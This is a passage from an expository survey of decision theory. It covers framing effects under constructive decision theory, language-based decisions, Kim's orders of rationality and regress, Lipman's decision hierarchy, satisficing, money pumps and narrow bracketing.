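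Incomplete preferences can also require extra states. Suppose someone can't rank a career in law against one in music, and she has no tests. A single state and a single utility function would either rank one career above the other or make them tie. The theorist can instead use one state with two utility functions that disagree, or keep one utility function and let each state combine an atom with a way of completing her ranking. Under the second option, she is uncertain about her own preferences as well as about the world. Under both, she prefers one program to another only when all the pairs in $\mathcal V$ support that preference. Blume and colleagues don't treat these gaps as a fault, because they consider it "absurd" to assume that people have complete preferences in complex problems.

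### Coherence and wording

The theory's most distinctive application is to *framing effects*, in which people choose differently when someone describes the same options in other words. In a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues, people chose between two treatments for lung cancer. One group saw these figures for how many of 100 patients would be alive:

| Treatment | After the treatment | After one year | After five years |
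|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Radiation | 100 | 77 | 22 |

Another group saw how many would die, for example 10 after surgery and none after radiation. Only 18% of those who read about survival preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths.

Blume and colleagues treat "90 of 100 patients live" and "10 of 100 patients die" as separate primitive tests. If a person's theory of the world doesn't connect them, some atoms make one true and the other false, so "if the survival figures hold, have surgery" and "if the mortality figures hold, have surgery" are different programs. She can prefer surgery under the first description and radiation under the second without violating cancellation. If her theory does include the equivalences, the programs lead to the same choices in every atom she considers possible. Cancellation then requires her to be indifferent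 between them, and therefore to choose the same treatment under both descriptions.

A person can therefore be coherent and still respond to wording. This result is useful because it separates two possible faults, having inconsistent preferences and failing to see that two descriptions match. But it may not explain the experiment. Most adults would surely agree, if asked, that 90 survivors out of 100 means 10 deaths. They may not have thought of it at the time, and the theory could represent this by leaving the connection out. However, someone might see the connection and still find the deaths more frightening. The theory can't count such a person as coherent if she prefers different treatments under the two descriptions.

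The theory would explain very little if a theorist could leave out whatever connection was convenient. Blume and colleagues point out that an experimenter who assumes a person maximizes expected utility can test what that person's theory of the world contains. Someone who accepts a statement as true won't care what a program would have her do if it were false. The experimenter can therefore offer her programs that differ only in that case and check whether she is indifferent between them.

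They also suggest measuring a framing effect by the probability of the states in which the two descriptions disagree. This measure doesn't work with their basic theorem, because the theorist can choose any positive probabilities, so the size of the effect could be almost anything between 0 and 1. The measure needs a setting in which preferences determine the probabilities, such as bets for fixed sums of money.

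Their treatment of insurance contains a mistake. In a 1993 experiment by Johnson and colleagues, people were willing to pay more for insurance against hospitalization for "any disease or accident" than for "any reason at all", which includes diseases and accidents. Blume and colleagues propose that people recognize each specific cause as an instance of the general description, but don't recognize that the specific causes cover every case. But then the general description would hold in every state where a specific one does, so it would be at least as probable. The observed result requires states in which the person has a disease or accident in mind but doesn't count it under "any reason at all". The framework allows such states, so the error affects only their explanation of the example.

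People can also miss logical connections. Few would see at a glance that "(A and B) or C" is equivalent to "not ((not A and not C) or (not B and not C))". To represent such people, Blume and colleagues drop the requirement that states obey ordinary logic. They take a finite list of tests, including compound ones, and replace the atoms with every way of marking each test true or false. If the list contains only "Everest is open" and "Everest is not open", there are now four possibilities, including one in which both are true. The theorems still hold with almost the same proofs. A theorist can restore particular rules of logic, for example by ruling out states in which a test and its negation are both true.

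### Learning facts, preferences and words

Carl may learn the result of a test, such as that Everest is open, or learn about his own preferences, for example by deciding that he likes one program more than another. Blume and colleagues prove that a theorist can represent both changes by ordinary updating if each state combines an atom with a way of completing Carl's ranking, and there is a single utility function. When Carl learns about Everest, he rules out some atoms, and when he forms a new preference, he rules out some completions. The career chooser who settles on law in effect learns which kind of state she is in.

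Like updating in Kim's theory, this doesn't cover possibilities Carl has never thought of, such as a freeze on his investment fund. Blume and colleagues say that becoming aware of new tests is a different kind of learning and leave it to future work.

"Constructive Decision Theory" presents it as an advantage that two people can have different languages. One investor might judge Alphabet by its price-to-earnings ratio and another by astrological tables, with neither understanding the other's terms. They can still trade shares as long as both understand "buy 100 shares" and "sell 100 shares". Each acts as though there were a set of states, but the theory doesn't require the two sets to match.

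### When the effects are descriptions too

In the original theory, language describes the conditions under which a person acts, but not the results of her actions. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) extends the theory so that language describes both. Its primitive actions have the form do(φ), meaning "make φ true", where φ is a statement in the same language as the tests. In the paper's example, a policymaker can raise the minimum wage to $15. This description of the action leaves open whether businesses will close or workers will lose their jobs, so different people may expect different results from the same action.

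Bjorndahl and Halpern fill in the missing detail with a *selection function*, which philosophers use to analyze statements about what would have happened. For each starting state, it picks out the "closest" state in which φ is true. The theorist infers which state is closest from the person's preferences. Suppose the policymaker is indifferent, given how things are now, between "raise the wage, with or without job losses" and "raise the wage without job losses". Bjorndahl and Halpern then take her to regard the state without job losses as at least as close as the one with them.

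Their theorem requires complete preferences that satisfy cancellation and three further axioms:

- Bringing about something that is already true is as good as doing nothing.
- If an action's description covers several more precise ones, then in each fully described situation the person is indifferent between the action and at least one of the precise versions. (The full axiom also covers descriptions of intermediate precision.)
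- Closeness, defined by her preferences as above, is transitive.

Anyone who satisfies all four behaves as if she first made each vague action precise and then maximized expected utility. States and outcomes are now the same things. In the proof, each state is a pair of atoms, one for how things are and one for how they were before the action, because the value of a result may depend on where the person started.

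The second of these axioms is hard to accept as a general rule. Suppose the policymaker thinks a higher wage is as likely as not to cause job losses. She would probably rank "raise the wage" below "raise the wage without job losses" and above "raise the wage with job losses". The axiom forbids this, because it requires her to treat the vague action as equivalent to one of the precise ones. She could satisfy it if her language included a test that determined whether jobs would be lost, such as whether employers can afford the increase. Her uncertainty would then be about the starting state. But this means adding states until each action has a definite result, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

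Bjorndahl and Halpern also want to let preferences depend on wording. A policymaker might react differently to "every citizen is paid at least $15 an hour" and "every business owner pays employees at least $15 an hour". The theory permits this if the two are separate primitive statements. It doesn't permit her to distinguish statements that are equivalent by logic alone, because the second axiom makes her indifferent between them. The same is true in their *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (2023), where they note that cancellation itself rules out such distinctions.

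The 2023 paper adds sequences of actions, such as walking to a café and then, if it is open, calling a friend. An atom describing the present may not determine what a person will do at the second step, because her first action may change which tests are true. Bjorndahl and Halpern therefore rewrite each plan in a standard form that gives, for each present atom, the first action and the plan that follows it. They prove that complete and transitive preferences that satisfy cancellation for plans in this form have an expected utility representation. A related paper, *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), discusses games in which a player's utility depends directly on language.

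### From one set of choices to a larger one

The theorem applies to whatever set of programs the theorist starts with. Blume and colleagues say they are "agnostic" about the source of this set, which could belong to one decision problem or a whole collection of them. Their theory therefore doesn't settle whether coherence must extend across problems. For the person with circular preferences among London, Dubai and Singapore, the theorem provides a model of each pair if the pairs are separate sets, but no model exists if all three cities belong to one set.

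When a person's preferences over a small set of programs are coherent, the theorem guarantees that a coherent extension exists. The theorist's model assigns every program in the language an outcome in each state, so it also ranks programs the person has never considered, though perhaps incompletely. As with Jeffrey's test of coherence, this shows only that her further preferences could fit the model.

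Suppose the only test is whether Everest is open, and Carl ranks four programs from best to worst: invest; invest if Everest is open, otherwise go to the Maldives; go to the Maldives if Everest is open, otherwise invest; go to the Maldives. If the theorist treats investing and the Maldives as two fixed outcomes, any probability above 0.5 that Everest is open fits this ranking, so the theorist might choose 0.6. Now suppose Carl also considers lotteries, and is indifferent between the second program and a lottery with a 0.9 chance of investing and a 0.1 chance of the Maldives. The theorist can keep the two states but must change the probability to 0.9.

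A new test splits each atom in two, unless Carl's theory of the world rules out one half. If he still ranks the old programs the same way, the old model can be kept as a less detailed version of the new one. In the earlier table of scores, investing scored 3 when Everest was open and the adviser recommended it. Suppose the new test is whether the weather is good, and the score divides into 2.5 for good weather and 0.5 for bad. The theorist can divide the atom's probability of 0.25 into 0.1 for good weather and 0.15 for bad. Investing then has a utility of 25 in good weather and about 3.33 in bad weather, and the average weighted by these probabilities is the original 12.

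By this test, this makes the model strongly stable in Kim's sense, but the theorist achieved this by choosing suitable probabilities, so it doesn't show that Carl had considered everything relevant. If the theorist has only preferences to go on, and outcomes can include the state, there is no more reason to call one of Jones's two probabilities for a sunny summer his real belief than the other.

When Carl thinks about the weather, he might also change his mind about the old programs, as he did when he first thought about the summit. His old and new rankings could both satisfy cancellation, and the theorist could build a model for each. The theorem doesn't require the two rankings to agree. If Carl's preferences are incomplete, the states may need rebuilding even if he doesn't change his mind, because new programs bring new ways of completing his ranking.

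### Two meanings of "constructive"

For Blume and colleagues, the theorist constructs the states and outcomes, starting from preferences Carl already has, whereas for Kim, Carl constructs them himself and has to defend the goal and assumptions he uses. Carl could use Blume and colleagues' theory to find that his preferences are inconsistent, but it could help him form preferences only by ruling out some combinations.

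The theories also judge the lung cancer patient differently. By Blume and colleagues' axioms, she is coherent if she prefers surgery under one description and radiation under the other, as long as she hasn't connected them. They explicitly take no position on whether she ought to have done so. Kim's agent must be able to justify how she described the problem, and "nobody mentioned deaths" is a poor reason to ignore them when the survival figures already imply how many there will be. (Kim's formal test of stability doesn't quite cover this case, because it adds detail to a model, whereas learning that two descriptions match removes states from it.)

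The two approaches can also work together. Blume and colleagues need a reason from outside their theory to count two outcomes as the same, and a goal could provide one. If Carl wants only an adventure, a trip to the Maldives is the same outcome whether or not Everest is open, and staying at home is also the same outcome either way. Given these two fixed outcomes, with different values and suitable lotteries between them, his preferences would determine how likely he thinks Everest is to be open. The probabilities would then depend on whether he described the outcomes correctly, and therefore on whether his goal was a reasonable one to adopt.

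## Choosing the goal, and judging the choice

An obvious complaint about Kim's standard is that it is too lenient. If people may judge each decision by whatever goal they adopt for it, they can avoid criticism by adopting a foolish one. Kim imagines Steve, who has to choose between two bets with the same expected winnings, one of which also brings a certain flogging. If Steve's only goal is to make as much money as possible, he should be indifferent between the bets. He is then rational* even if he chooses by tossing a coin, although considering the flogging would have taken him almost no effort.

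Kim replies that choosing a goal is a decision too. In Steve's first-order problem, the acts are the two bets, and in his second-order problem, they are the goals he could adopt for choosing between the bets. He could aim to make as much money as possible, or to do so while minimizing physical pain. If he breaks ties with a coin, the first goal gives him a 0.5 chance of a flogging, while the second gives him the same expected winnings with no chance of a flogging. Kim concludes that Steve is first-order rational but second-order irrational. Kim says there is "no way the world could turn out" in which the second goal would leave Steve worse off by his own standards.

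Kim's claim doesn't follow from equal expected winnings. Suppose the harmless bet pays $200 if a coin lands heads, and the other pays $200 if it lands tails. If it lands tails, the wider goal has cost Steve $200, and he may think $200 worth a flogging. The claim does hold if the two bets pay the same amount however the coin lands, so suppose they do.

Kim doesn't think a wider goal is always better. If one bet offered untold wealth and the other lasting euphoria, it would be unclear whether Steve should aim for wealth, euphoria or both.

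### Three orders of rationality

A person can also ask how to choose goals for a whole series of decisions. Steve has to choose lunch on many days, and each time he could aim for health, speed or both. In a third-order problem, he chooses a policy for adopting goals across all these lunches. Kim has a name for people who fail at each order:

| Order | What the person chooses | Name for someone who fails | Example |
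|---|---|---|---|
| First | An act | Unintelligible | Prefers London to Dubai, Dubai to Singapore and Singapore to London |
| Second | A goal for one decision problem | Myopic | Ignores the flogging |
| Third | A policy for choosing goals in several problems | Flip-flopper | Ranks the same two jobs differently when the question changes |

Kim thinks these failures deserve different criticisms. It is hard to tell what someone values when her preferences run in a circle. Steve's indifference is easy to understand, because anyone can imagine comparing bets by money alone. His fault is that he hasn't thought enough about his ends.

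Kim also uses the second order to explain regret. Steve dresses for work with comfort as his only goal. The woman he has been pining for turns up unexpectedly, and he wishes he had worn something else. His clothes suited his goal, so he was first-order rational. According to Kim, Steve may regret his choice if and only if a different goal would have been best from the higher-order point of view and different clothes would have been best for that goal.

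This example is less clear than the flogging because she comes unexpectedly. Suppose smart clothes would reduce Steve's comfort by 2 units and be worth 40 units to him if she came. Dressing up is better on average only if the chance of her coming is above 0.05. If he had good reason to put it at 0.01, comfort was a sensible goal and he was unlucky. He may still wish he had dressed differently, but this wouldn't show that he had chosen badly. Kim's test therefore works only if "best" means best given what Steve knew when he got dressed.

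At the third order, Kim can criticize the students who reversed their preferences between two job offers. A student might aim to save money when she chooses between the jobs, and to continue her travels when she fills in a matching salary. Her preferences could be coherent each time, and Kim sees nothing irrational in adopting different goals for different problems. But he thinks she has no coherent strategy for evaluating job offers if her ranking of the same two jobs depends on how she is asked. He adds that reversals disappear in experiments where they cost people money, and takes this to mean that people then have to face the third-order problem.

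A policy can involve different goals without being incoherent, though. Someone who judges weekday lunches by health and weekend lunches by pleasure may have thought the matter through. Similarly, a student who firmly preferred to aim for savings when choosing and travel when matching could have coherent preferences between policies. Her policy still looks bad, because both goals bear on the same choice of job and the form of the question gives her no reason to favor one of them.

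Kim recognizes some of this difficulty. He admits it may be hard to say what the students' goals were, and he finds flip-floppers "more difficult to assess" than the other two types. In a footnote, he cites the writer G. K. Chesterton, who thought such people missed the joys of commitment but called their outlook "perfectly possible, rational and manly".

### By his own lights

Kim's criticism of Steve depends on what Steve's "own lights" are. They can't be the goal he adopted, making money, because a flogging doesn't make a bet any less profitable. The second-order problem needs a goal of its own, and if that goal is also to make money, Steve has no reason to prefer the wider goal. He would then be rational* at both orders. So when Kim calls Steve "clearly second-order irrational", Kim must be assuming that Steve cares about pain even while ignoring it.

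This might seem to bring back all-things-considered rationality. If Steve's own standards include everything he cares about, Kim is judging him by the kind of standard he argued no human could have.

Kim doesn't discuss this objection, but he could answer it with his account of values as preferences that hold when all else is equal. Apart from the flogging, Steve's two bets are equal, so if Steve values avoiding pain, that alone makes the harmless bet better. He doesn't need to know how much money would make up for a flogging, or have any view about donkeys in hats. The account also explains why Kim hesitates over the choice between wealth and euphoria, where each bet is better according to a different value.

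But suppose the bet with the flogging pays one dollar more, however the coin lands. All else is no longer equal, so Steve's values don't settle the matter. Most people would think it almost as foolish to accept a flogging for a dollar as to accept one for nothing. To criticize Steve for it, Kim needs to appeal to a second-order goal that determines how money trades off against pain. Steve may well have one, such as enjoying the coming year, and it could leave out most of what he cares about. But if his second-order goal makes a dollar worth a flogging, Kim can criticize him only by appealing to yet another goal.

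Kim seems willing to accept such results in the dissertation, where the man with the two bets is called John. He cites Hume's remark that it isn't irrational to prefer the destruction of the world to the prick of one's finger, and says he doesn't share the intuition that myopia is "irrational full stop". So he can answer the complaint about leniency without a complete standard, but his answer gives him less to say against Steve than it first seemed to.

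It is also unclear what the second-order problem adds. If Steve compares the two goals by asking which bet each would lead him to take, he has already compared the bets for both money and pain, and could take the harmless one. Choosing a goal separately is more useful if he does it on general grounds, before looking closely at the options. For example, he might decide to judge bets by money alone because casinos don't flog their customers. This would save him effort at very little risk. If he ever took a bet that led to a flogging, he would have followed a good policy in a case it didn't suit.

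### Goals that justify themselves

If Steve ought to choose his goal well, perhaps he also ought to choose well the goal he uses to choose it, and so on without end. In *Deciding How to Decide*, Smith (1991) asks whether there is such a regress problem. In later work on moral theories, Smith proposes that, in the simplest cases, the subjectively right act is the one recommended by the highest-ranked decision guide the person can use. The guide might be to maximize expected value, or to do what one's predecessor in office did in similar circumstances. This would stop the regress if the ranking didn't depend on further deliberation about how to rank the guides.

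Kim doubts that rationality requires people to be rational at every order. If it does, he suggests that they can stop the regress by adopting *self-justifying goals*. Suppose Steve's goal in some decision is to be a good son, and he is committed to using the same goal in every higher-order problem. When he asks which goal to adopt, he judges the candidates by the standard of being a good son, and the goal of being a good son comes out best. The answer is the same at every order, so he gains nothing by going higher.

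As an exception, Kim notes that aiming at something isn't always the best way to get it. If Steve tends to sabotage himself, he may be a better son when he isn't trying to be one. Or suppose an insomniac has a 0.3 chance of falling asleep if she tries to, and 0.7 if she tries to finish a chapter of her book. By the standard of falling asleep, finishing the chapter is the better goal, so the goal of falling asleep doesn't justify itself. Kim thinks that self-justifying goals are usually available, and that there may be something pathological about people who can't adopt one.

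More seriously, the method works equally well for bad goals. Suppose Steve's aim at every order is to make as much money as possible. He is then indifferent between his two bets, and between the narrow goal and the wider one, since both lead to the same expected winnings. He is therefore rational* at every order even if he ends up with the flogging. If the bet with the flogging pays a dollar more, the goal of making money is strictly better by its own standard. Kim could reply that the real Steve isn't committed to money at every order because he also cares about pain. This is surely true of most people, but then the criticism of Steve depends on what he happens to value, and the regress ends wherever he refuses to question a goal.

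### A hierarchy that closes

Economists face a similar regress when they try to describe people who find it hard to work out the best act. Savage raised the problem with a bet on a remote digit of π. His theory requires a person to act on everything that follows from what she knows, including the digit, which follows from the definition of π. But computing it could take more effort than the prize is worth. An economist who says that she picks the best way of deciding, taking the effort of thinking into account, assumes that she can find the best way of looking for the best act. That seems odd if she can't find the act itself.

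Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, proves that such a model can be consistent. He imagines someone who can take either $100 or a payment that depends on whether a 500-digit number is prime. The payment is nothing if it is and $200 if it isn't. The number is written in front of her, so in one sense she has all the information. But she doesn't know what follows from it, so Lipman treats the payment as uncertain from her point of view. She then has the further option of trying to work out whether the number is prime. She may be unsure how hard that would be, and she could look for a book of methods, and so on.

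Lipman builds these options in levels. Let $D_0$ be the set of ordinary acts and $S_0$ the set of states that describe her uncertainty about them. $D_1=D(S_0)$ adds every procedure for reducing that uncertainty before she acts. $S_1$ describes any uncertainty she has about those procedures, and $D_2$ contains every procedure for learning about $S_0$ and $S_1$ together. In general, $D_{n+1}=D(\bar S_n)$, where $\bar S_n$ is all the uncertainty up to level $n$. The hierarchy *closes* at a level if higher levels add no new options.

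It doesn't generally close after all the finite levels. Consider a procedure that starts with a computation from the first level, continues with one that first becomes available at the second level, then one from the third, and so on. It isn't in $D_n$ for any finite $n$, because it eventually uses something from a higher level. But it is a way of learning about the uncertainty in all the finite levels combined, so it belongs in the model. If ω stands for the first position after all the finite numbers, then

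$$D_\omega=\bigcup_{n<\omega}D_n\;\subsetneq\;D(\bar S_\omega)$$

Lipman therefore continues the hierarchy through the infinite ordinals, which are positions that come after all the finite ones. The *cofinality* of a limit position α, written cf(α), is the length of the shortest sequence of earlier positions that climbs all the way up to it. He proves that the hierarchy closes at α if and only if every procedure $d$ in $D(\bar S_\alpha)$ satisfies

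$$\operatorname{cf}(\alpha)>\max\{\xi,\ \#H_d\}$$

Here $\#H_d$ is the number of histories of computation that $d$ can produce, and ξ is a limit on how many levels of uncertainty a single computation can use. If this condition holds, no procedure can use enough levels to reach α, so every procedure appears at some level before α.

The number of histories has an upper limit. If *L* is the set of possible results of a computation, a second theorem shows that

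$$\#H_d\le\sum_{n<\omega}(\#L)^n$$

For any given size, some position has a larger cofinality, so the hierarchy must close somewhere. For example, suppose every computation gives a yes or a no, and ξ is finite. If every procedure takes at most ten steps, each has at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 histories, and the hierarchy closes at ω. If procedures can go on without limit, each may have a countable infinity of histories but no more, so the hierarchy closes by the first uncountable position.

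Lipman stresses that the economist builds the hierarchy to describe all the person's options and how she perceives them, so the person doesn't have to go through the levels herself. Once the description is complete, he thinks the economist has to assume that she chooses what seems best to her. Her perceptions may be badly wrong, and no procedure can remove the uncertainty about itself. The theorem also doesn't show how to derive her perceptions from the facts of her situation, and Lipman expects them to depend on how her options are presented. Someone with 45,000 strategies will probably notice that the first is worse than the second, but may not notice if the better one is in row 20,000.

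Lipman's result removes an inconsistency from models of limited rationality, but it can't show that Steve has a good goal. Lipman takes as given how good each option seems to the person, including the option of thinking further. If Steve never thinks of the flogging, taking that bet can be optimal given how he perceives his options.

### When to stop thinking

Ordinary people stop deliberating about how to decide after very few steps. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), asks what could make stopping rational. On Lin's account, a person has to stop after finitely many steps, and she stops with good reason once further deliberation about how to decide is no longer obviously better than performing one of the available acts. Someone choosing a sandwich can reach this point almost at once. Steve hasn't reached it if he can see that a moment's thought about his goal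 would save him from a flogging, but he may have if he has no reason to suspect that a bet involves anything besides money.

A person may also need to stop looking for new options. In *Decision theory and the rationality of further deliberation*, Douven (2003) points out that Bayesian decision theory takes the agent's options as given, although how she arrived at them affects how we judge her choice. If someone picks the better of two hotels without checking whether there is a third, the theory covers only the comparison she made. Douven shows how a recognizably Bayesian theory can take such facts into account.

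*Satisficing, Meta-Reasoning, and the Rationality of Further Deliberation*, a later chapter by Ackerman, Douven and colleagues, reviews several models of when to search further. One is based on the "secretary problem", in which an employer sees candidates one at a time in random order and can't go back to anyone she has rejected. Suppose there are three candidates and she wants the best one. If she hires the first, her chance of success is 1/3. If she rejects the first and then hires the next one who is better, her chance is 1/2. She can follow this rule without deliberating after each candidate about whether to see another. But the rule suits her only if hiring the second-best candidate is no better for her than hiring nobody. If any competent secretary would do, she may have good reason to hire the first. A stopping rule therefore still needs a goal, and someone can ask whether that goal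 is the right one.

### Good methods with bad results

Steve acts correctly by the standard of a badly chosen goal. Conversely, a sensible way of deciding can lead to a poor choice. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes a traveler who wants a hotel room for a conference and decides to book the first one she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. This method, known as *satisficing*, is quick and usually works well. But she may reject an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, then book a barely adequate one for $149. If someone showed her the two rooms side by side, she would probably change her mind.

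It seems paradoxical to say that it was rational for her to act irrationally. Many researchers on limited rationality avoid this by counting an act as rational whenever it results from a rational way of deciding. Thorstad objects that this gives the wrong verdict in cases like the well-known bat-and-ball puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, though the correct answer is 5. There is evidence that they suspect they might be wrong. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so their way of deciding when to check may be rational, but the answer is still a mistake, and so is a bet based on it.

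Another approach lowers the standard so that an act only has to be good enough. The philosopher Michael Slote gives the example of a homeowner who sells for a satisfactory price when she could get more with no extra delay or risk. Thorstad finds it hard to see how turning down the extra money could be rational, since the homeowner could at least give it to charity.

Thorstad's own solution is to judge acts and methods separately but by the same standard. Each is rational only if no alternative of its kind has a higher expected utility. The time and effort of thinking count when we judge the method but not when we judge the choice of room. The traveler therefore chose her method rationally and her room irrationally, which is not a paradox because the two verdicts are about different choices.

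This also changes the regress problem. A person faces one decision problem about what to do, another about how to decide, and perhaps another about how to choose a way of deciding. Thorstad thinks people probably face only the first few of these, because they can't respond to considerations at higher levels. Each problem can have its own solution, even if that is to do nothing, so nobody has to solve an infinite series of problems before acting. Thorstad considers infinite hierarchies like Lipman's far removed from the problems of people with limited minds, though Lipman never asked people to think through the levels themselves.

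Kim also judges each order separately, but he and Thorstad would disagree about the hotel. If we treat the traveler's four requirements as her goal, booking the $149 room is first-order rational by Kim's standard, because it is the only one of the two available rooms that meets all four. If the requirements were a sensible choice given how long a fuller search would take, she is second-order rational too. Kim would then find no mistake at either order, and by his test she has no reason for regret. Thorstad can call the room a mistake because he judges it by everything about the two rooms that matters to her, including their prices and a rewards program she never considered.

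Thorstad's verdict fits better with how the traveler would react to seeing the rooms side by side. It also assumes she had preferences that she didn't use when she decided. That is plausible here, because most travelers could say without much thought that $49 is a lot to pay for being a mile or so closer. Where money, convenience and comfort favor different rooms, Kim would deny that the traveler's values determine which room is better until she adopts a goal, so Thorstad's standard may not yield a verdict.

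### From a narrow standard to degrees of rationality

Kim changed views on how far to extend the demand for coherence between the dissertation and the later article. The dissertation has only the first two orders. In it, Kim considers two ways to make the first-order standard stricter, so that a myopic person wouldn't count as rational even in a narrow sense.

An account between the local and comprehensive ones could require people to deliberate about their goals. Kim objects that this would start an endless regress, since second-order deliberation would require third-order deliberation, and that it would be much like requiring all-things-considered rationality. The account could instead require particular goals, such as the wider one in the flogging case. Kim asks where such an obligation could come from, if not from the person's own higher-order choice. An obligation to consider all of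 one's goals would again lead to the comprehensive account. He concludes that there is "no stable middle ground" between the two.

In the article, Kim looks for a middle position by adding the third order and replacing the single demand for coherence across problems with a series of assessments. A person can be assessed for coherence in one decision, in a few related ones, or in a very large class of them. As the class grows, the assessment covers judgments that stay stable across more problems, so it becomes relevant to her background attitudes. Kim compares rationality to competence, which people can have to different degrees and for different purposes.

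The two positions are closer than they first appear. The dissertation rejects a stricter requirement, and the article still makes coherence within one decision the minimal standard. Kim also still doubts that people have to keep ascending to higher orders. He adds a way to compare people without requiring anyone to reach the top of the scale, just as we can call one chess player better than another without expecting either to play perfectly.

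This lets Kim answer the worry that people could avoid incoherence by dividing up their problems. Someone with circular preferences among London, Dubai and Singapore might split them into three separate problems. Any two of her preferences are coherent together, since preferring London to Dubai and Dubai to Singapore, for example, fits a single ranking. The conflict appears only when the assessment covers all three. Kim can then call her a flip-flopper, even though she meets his minimal standard in each problem.

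The comparison with competence has limits, however. If Ann is coherent in all the decisions in which Ben is, and in some others too, she is more coherent than Ben. But if Ann is coherent about food and inconsistent about jobs, while Ben is the reverse, Kim's account doesn't determine which of them is more rational. Being coherent across fewer problems is also not always a fault. The woman who judges her lunches by health on weekdays and by pleasure at weekends may rank the same two dishes in opposite orders, and she has a good reason to. Kim would need to say which decisions a person ought to judge by one standard, but does not do so in the article.

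## What separate standards cost across several choices

Conflicting preferences can leave a person worse off, most famously through a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look attractive to her at the time but together bring her back to where she started with less money.

### Pumping the job applicant

Take a student who reversed her preference between the two job offers. When she chooses, she picks job B, which pays more, over job A, which has more vacation, but her matching answer implies that A is better by $3,500 a year. Suppose she holds an offer of A. A trader lets her keep it or pay $100 to swap it for B, and she pays. The trader then gives her the matching task, infers from her answer that she prefers A, and charges her another $100 to swap back. She has job A again but is $200 poorer, and after ten rounds she has lost $2,000.

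The pump works only under demanding conditions. The trader must be able to repeat the trades and change the question each time, and the student's preference must change with the question. She must not foresee the trades or learn from them. The second trade is also harder to arrange, because an offer to swap B for A at a price of $100 is itself a choice between two jobs, and when she chooses, she prefers B. To get her back to A, the trader needs her to agree beforehand to any swap that her matching answer supports. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students were bound in this way, since they had to sell a bet whenever the offer reached the price they had named.

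Someone who thinks that coherence applies only within one decision problem can reply that a student who sees the whole sequence faces a single new problem with three possible results: job A, job B less $100, and job A less $200. If her goal gives money any weight, the third result is worse than the first, whatever she wants from a job. Local Coherence then rules out the third result, and she doesn't need a view about anything beyond these trades.

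This reply is sound, but it means she can't divide her choices into separate problems however she likes. She has to judge the trades together because they all affect which job she ends up with and how much she has paid. The reply also doesn't help her if she doesn't foresee the sequence, although she can stop when she notices the loss.

She could stop the pump without deciding which job she prefers, by never paying to return to a job she has paid to leave. But she would then end up with whichever job she didn't start with. If one of the jobs would suit her much better, ending up with the other could be far worse for her than losing $200, so she needs more than protection from traders.

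### Reversals in markets

People seem to respond when reversals cost them money. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) put participants through a money pump. Kim is referring to this experiment when he says that reversals disappear once they cost people money.

But preference reversals can fade without a money pump. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people price bets in a second-price auction, where the winner's price depends on the next-best bid. The usual reversals appeared in the first round, with or without money at stake. By the fifth round, people's bids generally agreed with their choices, and the usual reversals were no longer more common than the opposite kind. People who priced the bets individually gave similar answers to the auction bidders in the first round but different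 ones by the fifth, so repetition alone doesn't explain the change. Reversals persisted in the later trading experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, so not every market removes them.

Shubatt and Yang's *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024, revised 2025) offers a theory that may explain why people can avoid a pump even when they can't rank the jobs consistently. Shubatt and Yang propose that two options are easier to compare when they are similar feature by feature, or when one is close to being better in every respect. In their model, preference reversals arise from the difficulty of comparisons. Jobs A and B are hard to compare because they differ sharply in both salary and vacation, while job A is easy to compare with job A less $200.

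### A loss without a trader

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a pair of choices in which people lose money even though nobody is trying to exploit them. They asked participants to look at both choices before making either.

| Decision | Option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: a sure gain of $240 | 84% |
| First | B: a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
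| Second | C: a sure loss of $750 | 13% |
| Second | D: a 75% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

Most participants, 73%, chose both A and D. Because both decisions count, we can add up the results:

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | $240 − $0 = $240 | $240 − $1,000 = −$760 |
| B and C | $1,000 − $750 = $250 | $0 − $750 = −$750 |

B and C together offer the same chances as A and D, with $10 more in each case. Economists say that B and C *dominate* A and D: for any amount of money, they give at least as good a chance of ending up with that amount or more. Because the two gambles are independent, a person with A and D may still end up with more money than a person with B and C. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman 2020) reports that everyone picked the better combination when Tversky and Kahneman offered the two combinations as single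 gambles.

Each popular choice is easy to understand. Choosing A means giving up $10 of average winnings for certainty. C and D both lose $750 on average, but D leaves a chance of losing nothing. Kahneman and Tversky's *prospect theory* predicts this pattern, since it holds that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose.

Unlike the student with the job offers, who applied two standards to the same jobs, the people who chose A and D may have had only one standard, a fixed ranking of gains and losses that they applied to each decision separately. Economists call this *narrow bracketing*. A person who brackets *broadly* ranks the combinations instead. Using the same standard for every decision is therefore not enough to prevent a loss, because the person must also apply it to the combined results.

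### Who can bracket narrowly without loss

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, prove that almost any narrow bracketer can make a choice like A and D. Their theorem covers people who have complete preferences, prefer more money to less, and value each gamble $L$ the same as some sure amount, its *certainty equivalent* $CE_L$. The *risk premium* is the average payoff $\mu_L$ minus this amount:

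$$\pi_L=\mu_L-CE_L$$

Suppose adding a fixed sum to every payoff of some gamble changes a person's risk premium for it by more than δ. Then there is a pair of independent two-option choices in which the person picks a combination that is worse by δ than another available one.

For example, suppose Ann values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $40, so her risk premium is $10. If both payoffs are $1,000 higher, she worries less about the risk and values the gamble at $1,048, so her premium is only $2. Offered the first gamble or a sure $41, she takes the $41. Offered the second gamble or a sure $1,047, she takes the gamble. Together, these choices give her an even chance of $1,041 or $1,141. The opposite choices would have given her an even chance of $1,047 or $1,147. She gave up $9 on average by turning down the first gamble, when she could have avoided the same amount of risk by turning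 down the second and giving up only $3.

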